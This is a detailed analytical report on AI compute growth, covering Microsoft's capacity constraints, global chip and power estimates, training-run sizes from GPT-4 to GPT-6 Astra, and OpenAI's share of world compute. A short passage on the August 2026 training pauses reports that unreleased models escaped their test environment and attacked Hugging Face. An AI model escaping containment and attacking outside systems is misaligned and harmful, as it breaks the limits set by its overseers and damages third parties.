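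The next table combines figures from the April call, the July call (Microsoft (2026)) and The Straits Times' *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business* (2026). Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, and "short-lived equipment" is mostly processors, memory and storage.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capital spending | Share on short-lived equipment | Capacity added | Azure sales, change on a year earlier |
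|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $31.9 billion | Two-thirds | 1 GW | +40% |
| April to June | $41 billion | Two-thirds | 1 GW | +43% |
| July to September | $45.2 billion | Three-quarters | 24 data centres, no figure in GW | +48% |

A shortage of capacity could come from a lack of chips as well as a lack of power. Microsoft's "dock-to-live" time, the delay between a GPU's arrival and its first use, is better evidence of which is lacking. In the company's largest regions it fell by nearly 20% between January and late April 2026, and by nearly 50% over the fiscal year to June. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin also came online in April, six weeks early. Hood said in July that Microsoft quickly sold whatever capacity it gained by plugging in chips faster. But the calls gave the reduction only as a percentage. The measurement presumably starts when the hardware reaches a data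 centre, so it may miss chips that sit in a warehouse because their building isn't ready.

Microsoft's equipment purchases in the first half of 2026 roughly matched the powered capacity it added, so any stock of unused chips probably did not grow much. Epoch AI estimates that servers and network equipment cost $26 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that price, the about $49 billion Microsoft spent on short-lived equipment was enough to fill 1.9 GW, and it added 2 GW of capacity.

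The check could be wrong in either direction. Part of the money went on ordinary servers, which would leave fewer AI chips to power. But some of the 2 GW may be in rented sites where the landlord supplies the chips, which would leave less power for Microsoft's own. Microsoft also did not specify whether its gigawatts are IT power or facility power.

Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about $5 billion below its own forecast because some outside cloud companies delivered capacity late, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft's Surging Cloud Sales Show AI Spending Paying Off*. The article doesn't give the cause of the delays, which could be power, construction or hardware.

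### The deployment lag

Technicians still have to mount, connect and test the chips that Epoch AI counts as delivered, so some of them are always off, even where power is plentiful. If the stock grows at a steady rate and every chip takes the same time to go into service:

*share not yet running = 1 − (yearly growth factor)^(−lag in years)*

With the stock growing 2.6-fold a year, the share depends on the lag as follows:

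- one month: 8%
- half a quarter: 11%
- one quarter, Epoch AI's assumption: 21%
- two quarters: 38%

Under Epoch AI's assumption, about a fifth of the world's delivered capacity would therefore be off even without a shortage of power. The share also depends on how fast the stock grows. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, a one-quarter lag would leave about 10% off.

As with late projects, the lag affects growth only while it is changing. If it lengthened from one quarter to two over a year, running capacity would grow about 2.0-fold that year while delivered capacity grew 2.6-fold. If it instead halved, as at Microsoft, running capacity would grow 2.9-fold. A company can make that gain only once, because the lag cannot fall below zero.

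### Chips and power worldwide

If millions of chips were waiting for power, the chips delivered would need much more electricity than the world's AI data centres can supply, so comparing that demand with the data centres' capacity should in principle reveal the idle chips.

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. The chips' rated power is 12 GW, which Epoch AI multiplies by 2.5 to cover overheads. That multiplier is on the high side, since the ratios Epoch AI applies to individual data centres are about 2.1 for hyperscalers and 2.4 for other operators. At 2.1, the total would be 25 GW. For its older data on GPU clusters, Epoch AI multiplied chip power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and then by PUE, which gives a similar range.

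To compare this with the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database, the figures have to refer to the same kind of power and the same date. At the usual ratio of 1.74, 12 GW of chips need about 21 GW of IT power. The published power estimate stops at the end of 2025, so the chips delivered since then require a projection:

1. The stock was about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and about 32 million in mid-2026. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached about 48 million at the end of November.
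2. The 28 million H100e added in those eleven months need about 24 GW of IT power, at the 0.85 kW per H100e typical of sites with Nvidia's recent chips.
3. Together with the older chips, that makes 45 GW. With a lag of one quarter, only chips delivered by the end of August would be running, and they need 36 GW.

The 96 sites had 15.1 GW of IT power in late November, according to Epoch AI. Their share of the world's deployed AI computing capacity was 46% in early December, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing the 15.1 GW by each of these percentages gives the world's powered capacity:

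| Coverage of the 96 sites | Powered capacity worldwide | Share of the 45 GW left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 19 GW | 57% |
| 46% | 33 GW | 27% |
| 30% | 50 GW | None |

The middle row would match an unremarkable lag of about four months. But at 79% coverage, more than half of all delivered capacity would be idle, and at 30%, the world would have more powered capacity than chips to fill it. The interval is too wide to show whether there is a large idle inventory. An excess of 4.5 GW, a tenth of all delivered capacity, would be detectable only if Epoch AI knew its coverage to within about six percentage points.

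Even the middle row depends on Epoch AI's chip-sales data, because Epoch AI uses that data to estimate coverage. Dividing by that coverage mostly reproduces the number of chips sold, less an allowance for deployment. If 10 million H100e were sitting in warehouses, the true deployed total would be smaller than Epoch AI thinks and the true coverage of its sites would be higher, but the calculation would still show nothing unusual.

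The estimates of the sites' computing capacity have a similar weakness, because at most sites Epoch AI infers the type of chip from its data on who owns which chips. Only the power figures, which are based on cooling equipment, permits and substations, provide a check that is independent of the sales data. They show how many chips a site could run, but a powered building can still have empty racks.

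At the four largest sites' average of 0.93 kW per H100e, the 15.1 GW can run about 16 million H100e, so at least a third of the projected stock very probably has power. Errors in the power figures for individual sites partly cancel across all 96, but a bias in the cooling model would not.

A fuller census of sites would help, but coverage is growing slowly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes an earlier dataset of more than 500 systems that covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. In September 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 44% with 86 sites, and ten more sites raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because the world total was also growing. Many of the missing sites are probably below 100 MW. Epoch's database also mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Their older chips use more power per H100e, so scaling up from the newer sites probably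 understates the world's powered capacity somewhat.

### Power and buildings, or chips and memory

Nadella's remark made power and buildings look like the scarce input, but by 2026 buyers were also paying much more for components. In April Microsoft planned capital spending of about $190 billion for calendar 2026 and attributed $25 billion of it, or 13%, to higher component prices. (It later lowered the total to about $175 billion, but only because an accounting change moved some leases out of capital spending.)

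The two explanations predict different things about inventories and prices:

| | If power and buildings are scarce | If chips and memory are scarce | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Chips wait for buildings | Powered buildings wait for chips | Chips were waiting at Microsoft in late 2025 |
| Time from delivery to use | Long | Short | Nearly halved at Microsoft by mid-2026 |
| Component prices | Steady or falling | Rising | Rising in 2026 |
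| Rent for running chips | High | High | High in July 2026, by Hood's account |

High rents could result from either shortage, because both make a running chip valuable, so they are evidence only against a glut. Hood cited prices in the spot market, where customers rent hardware at short notice, as a sign that demand exceeded supply, though she gave no figures. This fits Huang's forecast, made a year ago, that there would be no excess compute for two to three years.

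Component prices are more informative, because a power shortage alone would not explain their rise. A buyer with nowhere to install more chips has little reason to bid up the price. Two suppliers' results are consistent with a component shortage. Higher component costs are reducing Nvidia's gross margin, and the memory maker SK Hynix posted a record profit in October 2026, according to NDTV Profit. But memory also goes into ordinary servers and personal computers, and Microsoft blamed memory prices for part of the weakness in PC sales, so a memory shortage does not necessarily mean a shortage of finished AI accelerators.

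In July, Hood answered a question about overbuilding by saying that processors have relatively short lead times, so Microsoft can commit to land and buildings first and buy the expensive hardware late. This suggests that Microsoft can still get chips when it needs them, because buying late would be risky if chips were the main constraint. Buying late is also a sensible response to the problem Nadella described, because it leaves fewer chips waiting for a building. In April, an analyst had asked whether component constraints would hold back Microsoft's spending, and Hood said she felt "quite good" about working through them.

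Power and buildings were therefore probably the tighter limit for Microsoft in late 2025. By mid-2026 components had also become a serious constraint, at least because of their price. Which constraint matters more depends on the site. Cheaper memory would not speed up connection of the Texas sites delayed by the governor's pause, while a faster grid queue would not help a developer that already has a powered building.

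Money is a third possible limit. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth at the frontier. In June, it had found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Both findings can hold as long as lenders are willing to cover the shortfall. In July, Microsoft expected to generate more cash than it spends through June 2027, but in October Hood said it would raise additional funds when the terms were attractive.

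## From GPT-4 to GPT-5: how fast the largest training run has grown

The largest known training run grew about 25-fold between March 2023 and July 2025, or fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI chips grew nearly as fast from the end of 2023 to mid-2025, at about 3.9-fold a year, but its growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year. It is hard to tell whether training runs have slowed too, because the leading developers do not publish how much compute they use.

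### How outsiders estimate training compute

Developers train a model in two stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training then adjusts it with examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Training compute includes both stages of the final run, but not earlier experiments.

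Outsiders can estimate the compute used in a training run if they know roughly how many chips it used and how long it lasted. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2026) does this for GPT-4, using rumours that OpenAI trained it on 20,000 to 25,000 A100s. Each A100 can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so three months at 40% utilisation gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With utilisation between 35 and 50%, the rumoured chip counts give a range of 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

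The other main method needs no information about the chips:

*training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and the active ones are those the model uses for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters and about 15 trillion tokens of training data, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *How to update if pre training is dead*, also on LessWrong, gives about 3 × 10²⁴. This method works well when developers publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep both secret for their best models. It also covers only pre-training.

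When developers disclose too little for either method, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores (*Models over 1e25 FLOP*). This is the weakest of the three methods, because a developer with better techniques can reach the same score with less compute.

Training costs can occasionally be used to check compute estimates. According to the blogger Willison (2025), Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Grok 4 cost around $500 million, or about $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. At that price, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training budget would buy roughly 2 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1 to 2.5 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

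Different methods give quite different estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. The blogger tmychow puts its pre-training at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*. The comparison with DeepSeek-R1 in *How to update if pre training is dead* implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶, and Nesov thinks it was probably around 6 × 10²⁶. So when a developer discloses nothing about a model, an estimate could realistically be off by a factor of two.

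### GPT-4, Grok 3 and Grok 4

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The later records both belong to xAI.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 | Yearly growth since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 23 | 5.1× |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 25 | 4.0× |

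Growth from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is slower than growth from GPT-4 to Grok 3 because the record hardly rose in the five months between the two Grok models. With so few record-holders, the rate depends a lot on where the series ends and on the compute estimates. If Grok 4 used twice as much compute as estimated, growth since GPT-4 was 5.3× a year, and if it used half as much, 3.0×. The long-run rate of about 5× a year is less sensitive to any single model because Epoch AI fits it to many frontier models since 2020. Fourfold growth is at the bottom of that rate's 90% range.

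Some of the growth came from lower precision. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, and Nesov assumes that developers moved from 16-bit to 8-bit pre-training after GPT-4, doubling the operations per second they could get from the chips that followed the A100. In his series, pre-training compute grew about 60-fold from the models of 2023 to those of 2026, or fourfold a year. Without the change in precision, it would have grown about 3.1-fold a year. Developers could gain again by moving to 4-bit arithmetic, but each step down raises the operation count only once, and a lower-precision operation is not quite equivalent to a higher-precision one.

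The largest run has often not produced the best model. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is growth of at most about 1.6× a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger but did not clearly beat its rivals on benchmarks. Fourfold growth therefore describes only the largest training runs, and the compute used to train the most capable models grew much more slowly.

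### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

By its account, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to scale up reinforcement learning for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. Tripling post-training compute then improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and required far less extra compute because post-training was so small.

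Epoch AI estimates that the new techniques let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches an older model with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. The estimate is based on limited data, and the saving varies by benchmark.

This explains why OpenAI could make GPT-5 smaller, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or an even larger model. According to Epoch AI, post-training takes many experiments, and each is slower and more expensive on a large model because the model has to attempt many tasks. Post-training also needs high-quality data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI had little time, because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model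 is also cheaper to run, though OpenAI could have got some of that saving by training a small model to imitate a larger one.

GPT-4.5's reception probably strengthened the case for focusing on post-training. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. The larger pre-training run still brought the expected improvement. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, to predict how much GPT-4.5 should gain from its extra compute, and found that it matched or beat the prediction. But post-training had become a much cheaper way to improve a model.

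A shortage of sites explains the break less well, because OpenAI already had enough hardware for GPT-4.5 when it chose to train a smaller successor. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had predicted that regulation and construction times would cause a slowdown by limiting the supply of GPUs.

In September 2025, Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If a developer starts with 1 unit of post-training and keeps pre-training at 100 units, post-training would reach 100 units after eight months, but the total would only rise from 101 to 200. Another tenfold increase in post-training would bring the total to 1,100, so from then on, scaling post-training takes nearly as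 much extra compute as scaling the whole run. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good data or of tasks for reinforcement learning could still hold GPT-6 back.

### GPT-6 Astra and the missing figure for 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without saying how much compute it had used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. 第一财经's *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026) reports that pre-training took place at Stargate Abilene and was OpenAI's largest training project so far.

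Nvidia's Jensen Huang identified the chips as Grace Blackwells. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) gives his figure as 100,000 server racks, which cannot be right because, at 72 GPUs each, that many racks would hold more than half of the world's AI computing capacity in mid-2026.

The length of the run is less certain. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days but cites no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion does not independently confirm that length, because it is calculated from the same number of days at $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU per hour.

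With exactly 100,000 GPUs at about 2.5 H100e each, these assumptions give a rough range for Astra's pre-training. The last column shows average growth since GPT-4, over three and a half years.

| Case | Compute | Multiple of Grok 4 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, 90 days, 35% utilisation | 0.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 | 2.7× |
| 8-bit arithmetic, 100 days, 40% utilisation | 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.4 | 3.6× |
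| 8-bit arithmetic, 120 days, 50% utilisation | 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.1 | 4.0× |

A training run very probably exceeded Grok 4's total compute by September 2026. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Blackwells would reach that total in 29 days using 8-bit arithmetic, or 58 days using 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI would have had to finish its largest project unusually quickly to stay below it. If no run had used more compute than Grok 4's, growth since GPT-4 would have been only about 2.5× a year, the same as the growth in chip sales. Published estimates alone cannot show whether growth slowed to that rate or continued quickly in secret.

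Nesov puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, within the range in the table. He thinks this figure probably applies to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It is a guess based on the hardware he thinks a laboratory could spare for pre-training in late 2025 (about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 Trainium2 chips for three months), not a measurement of any model.

Epoch AI's prediction seems to have held, since even the lowest case for Astra is above the highest estimate for GPT-4.5. It is less clear whether growth returned to the long-run trend. Growth of 5× a year since GPT-4 would have required 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026, more than twice the highest case. Post-training could close part of the gap. If OpenAI used as much compute for it as for pre-training, the middle case would double to 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or growth of 4.3× a year. "More than 100,000" could also mean considerably more, though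 OpenAI would then probably have advertised a larger number.

Huang expects the next model to use 400,000 GPUs, which is the design capacity of all eight buildings at Abilene. In 100 days at 35% utilisation, those GPUs would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 8-bit arithmetic. Huang gave no date, but a model trained with that much computation would have to appear by about spring 2027 to keep growth since GPT-4 at fourfold a year.

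### The largest run the hardware allows

The largest single site, Colossus 2, was big enough to stay on the fivefold trend. In June 2026 it had about 1.1 million H100e. A 100-day run there at 35% utilisation would use 6.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 13 times as much as Grok 4. If SpaceXAI had started such a run in mid-June, it would have finished in late September, and the largest training run would have grown 5.3× a year since GPT-4. At the site's estimated size in late November, the same run would use 8.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 18 times as much as Grok 4. Both FLOP totals assume 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit would halve them.

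These totals are in line with earlier expectations. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* found that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would allow training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP over two to nine months. A nine-month run on Colossus 2 at its June size would reach 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The computing capacity of the largest site grows about 3.3× a year, which is not enough to sustain the trend on its own. Longer training runs have made up most of the difference. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4× a year. Together, the two rates give growth of about 4.6× a year. Over a longer period, Epoch AI's *Longest training run* attributes about a third of all scaling since 2018 to longer training.

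Training runs cannot keep getting longer. On the current trend they would last a full year around 2029 (90% range 2026 to 2036), and Epoch AI thinks runs longer than that are unlikely under present conditions. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one still finishing a very long run. Once run length stops growing, single-site runs at constant utilisation and precision can grow only as fast as the largest site.

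### Reasons to train something smaller

Training data is one limit on a run as large as Colossus 2 allows. Nesov assumes a developer has at most 200 trillion tokens of distinct training data. At the ratio of data to parameters he considers best, a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP uses 160 trillion tokens, but one of 6 × 10²⁷ would need 350 trillion. The developer could instead go through its data about 1.3 times and make the model about 1.3 times larger. That would reduce the benefit of the extra compute but not eliminate it. The limit of 200 trillion is a guess, and a reader of his post objects that images, video and code from users could make a developer's supply much larger.

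The finished model also has to be practical to run. A server must read the active parameters from memory for every step of an answer, and a model too large for one server has to pass work along a chain of servers. Nesov estimates that a model of the size he assumes for GPT-4.5 would have filled five of the eight-GPU Blackwell servers available around its release and produced at most 44 tokens per second. Newer racks, which link 72 GPUs, have eased this problem, so it was a better reason to limit model size in 2024 and 2025 than it is now.

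The chips have other uses. Running the roughly 440,000 Blackwells that Colossus 2 had in June for 100 days would cost $2.6 to 3.7 billion at the hourly prices in Infobae's calculation, five to seven times the cost of Grok 4. SpaceXAI would also have had to stop sharing the site with Anthropic and Cursor. Brockman said OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" that it dropped its video product, Sora, to concentrate on other work.

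Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates how many such runs the largest site could complete each month in 16-bit arithmetic. On the same basis, Colossus 2 at its June size could complete about 50 a month at 35% utilisation. When researchers do not yet know which methods work best, dozens of medium-sized runs can teach them more than a few weeks of one giant run.

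### The training pauses of August 2026

Safety concerns also delayed training in 2026. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI παρουσιάζει το Astra ως αφετηρία της εποχής AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI interrupted part of Astra's training in August, after other unreleased models had escaped their test environment and attacked the software platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused reinforcement learning intended for deployed models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August.

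A pause delays a training run but does not in itself make it smaller. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, a two-week delay lowers the record for training compute on any given date by about 5%, and a three-month delay lowers it by 29%. The run shrinks only if the laboratory keeps its release date and trains for less time. Cutting two weeks from a 100-day run removes 14% of its compute.

Either could have happened at OpenAI. The large run resumed only six days before Astra's release, so most of the work remaining on 28 August probably went into a later model. OpenAI has not published the compute it had planned for that run, so outsiders cannot tell whether the pause made Astra smaller. In any case, the August measures were too short to explain a gap of more than a factor of two between Astra's pre-training compute and the fivefold trend.

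### Training across several sites

A developer can exceed the limit of its largest site by linking several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their parameter updates.

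The links between sites then become a constraint. Nesov expects the largest models of 2026 to have about 10 trillion parameters in total. At one byte per parameter, each site has to send 10 terabytes at every exchange, which takes eight seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second. The chips sit idle during each transfer unless the developer can overlap it with computation, though making exchanges less often reduces the total idle time. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites, because much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which sites can do with little communication.

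Linked sites could already match Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin as serving both Microsoft and OpenAI. It projected 740,000 H100e at Atlanta for mid-June, and Wisconsin had 450,000 in the spring. Together that is about 1.2 million, slightly more than Colossus 2 had in June. Amazon's sites for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Madison and Ridgeland total about 1.5 million H100e if Madison grew as Epoch AI projected in June, which equals Colossus 2 in late November. But these sites use Amazon's own Trainium chips, so Anthropic would need software that runs efficiently on them at that scale, and it would have to serve its customers from other sites during the run.

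## OpenAI's share: how compute growth and run growth fit together

OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its total capacity for several years, so its figures are the best way to relate training runs to the world's stock of AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 9% of all the AI computing capacity sold by then. Its largest training run of 2026 probably used less than a tenth of its own chips.

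### OpenAI's capacity from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI gives its capacity in gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100e by assuming that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, and its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year because newer chips were more efficient. The last column below is calculated by division.

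| End of year | OpenAI's power | OpenAI's compute | World stock | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e | 6.4% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 6.7 million H100e | 5.8% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | about 20 million H100e | 8.7% |

OpenAI's fleet outgrew the world's stock of AI chips only in 2025, when the stock tripled and OpenAI's share of it rose. The share did not rise in 2024, when the stock grew at least as fast as the fleet. The 2023 share is slightly too high because the data for that year omit several chipmakers.

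Even OpenAI's growth in 2025 is uncertain. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This method gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power, and 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024. Compute would then have grown only 3.2-fold in 2025, barely faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because they refer to the end of the year, while annual spending has to be converted into a year-end rate. That is a good reason, but the two methods' 90% ranges for 2024 overlap widely.

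OpenAI's share at the end of 2025 is larger if we count only chips in operation. It is 11% if chips take one quarter to go into service and 15% if they take two.

### The other laboratories

Epoch AI has published estimates for five laboratories. The end-2025 figures come from its launch post for the data, and the 2024 figures, except OpenAI's, come from the documentation.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range for 2025 | Growth |
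|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 H100e | 1,743,000 H100e | 1.25–2.19 million | 4.5× |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 3.8× |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.7× |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.0× |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 3.0× |

SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are at the two Colossus sites. (The documentation gives a slightly higher median, 635,000.) The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are wide because their parent companies use many chips for other purposes. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% of the total. Meta also uses chips for the systems that choose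 posts and advertisements.

The figure for Anthropic is based on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, although Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it uses cheaper chips, which could help explain the difference. But OpenAI was describing a competitor, so the estimate is less reliable than OpenAI's figure for itself.

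The medians add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later. The five laboratories' share of all chips sold rose from 22% to 31%.

No comparable set of estimates exists for 2026, but spending has grown quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May gave each company 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, which for OpenAI would again be about four times as much compute as a year earlier.

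### Research, final runs and users

OpenAI divides its compute between research and development (R&D) and serving users. R&D includes the final training runs of released models, as well as running experiments, generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never releases.

| OpenAI | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on R&D compute | $5 billion | about $8 billion | 1.6× |
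| Of which final runs | about $0.5 billion | not published | |
| Spending on serving users | $1.8 billion | about $8 billion | 4.5× |
| R&D capacity at year's end | 280,000 H100e | 870,000 H100e | 3.1× |
| Capacity for users at year's end | 100,000 H100e | 870,000 H100e | 8.5× |

The 2024 spending figures come from press reports on investor documents, according to Epoch AI, and include projections for the fourth quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes it was spread over two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI reports a roughly even split between R&D and serving users. The last two rows apply each year's spending split to its year-end capacity, so they are approximate.

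By this calculation, OpenAI's R&D used 4.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2024 and 4.4% a year later, while the share that served its users rose from 1.5% to 4.4%. Almost all of the increase in OpenAI's share therefore went to serving users, and its R&D compute grew about as fast as the world's stock.

Final runs are a small part of R&D compute spending at other companies too. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers to compare them with OpenAI. Final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. MiniMax's share would be about 12% without its video models.

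These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. The figures cover only three companies, and none is for 2026.

A training run can use a small share of a year's compute and still occupy a large part of a laboratory's chips while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. If OpenAI's fleet grew steadily that year, it had about 200,000 H100e by mid-year, so the run used 20 to 50% of the fleet. For example, a run that uses a third of the chips for a third of the year uses only about a ninth of the year's compute.

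### The largest run as a product

The world's stock and the size of a run are connected by a chain of factors:

*training compute (FLOP) = world stock in H100e × laboratory's share × fraction given to the run × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilisation × seconds*

In the middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra's pre-training, used here as an example, 100,000 Blackwells ran 8-bit arithmetic for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The world's stock in mid-2026 was about 32 million H100e. If OpenAI's compute kept growing fourfold a year, it had about 3.5 million of them, or 11%. Astra's chips were equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 7% of OpenAI's fleet. At that utilisation, they would perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days.

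The 7% figure is rough, but even a run on 200,000 GPUs would use 14% of the fleet, which is below the lowest estimate of GPT-4.5's share. OpenAI's largest run grew while using a smaller fraction of the company's chips.

### When runs would outgrow the stock

Suppose the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and the stock 2.5-fold. The run's share of the stock then grows 4.5 ÷ 2.5 = 1.8-fold a year. The time it takes to reach a given share is:

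*years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(1.8)*

One H100e running for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform 6.8 × 10²¹ operations. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP equals 0.4% of what the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could do in that time. Starting from that share, the largest run would pass 5% after about four years and 100% after about nine.

That calculation mixes dates, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025, when the stock was about 12.2 million H100e. With a run and a stock of the same date, the results are:

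| Starting point | Starting share | Passes 5% | Passes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 0.6% | Early 2029 | Spring 2034 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (middle case) | 0.7% | Early 2030 | Spring 2035 |

The dates depend far more on the growth rates than on the starting share. Doubling the starting share brings both dates forward by only 14 months. But if runs grew 3.6-fold a year, as they did from GPT-4 to Astra's middle case, and the stock grew 2.6-fold, Astra's successors would need about 15 years to reach 100%.

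The share has hardly grown so far:

| Largest known run | Release | World stock at release | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.5 million H100e | 0.6% |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | about 8 million H100e | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 12 million H100e | 0.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (middle case) | September 2026 | about 38 million H100e | 0.7% |

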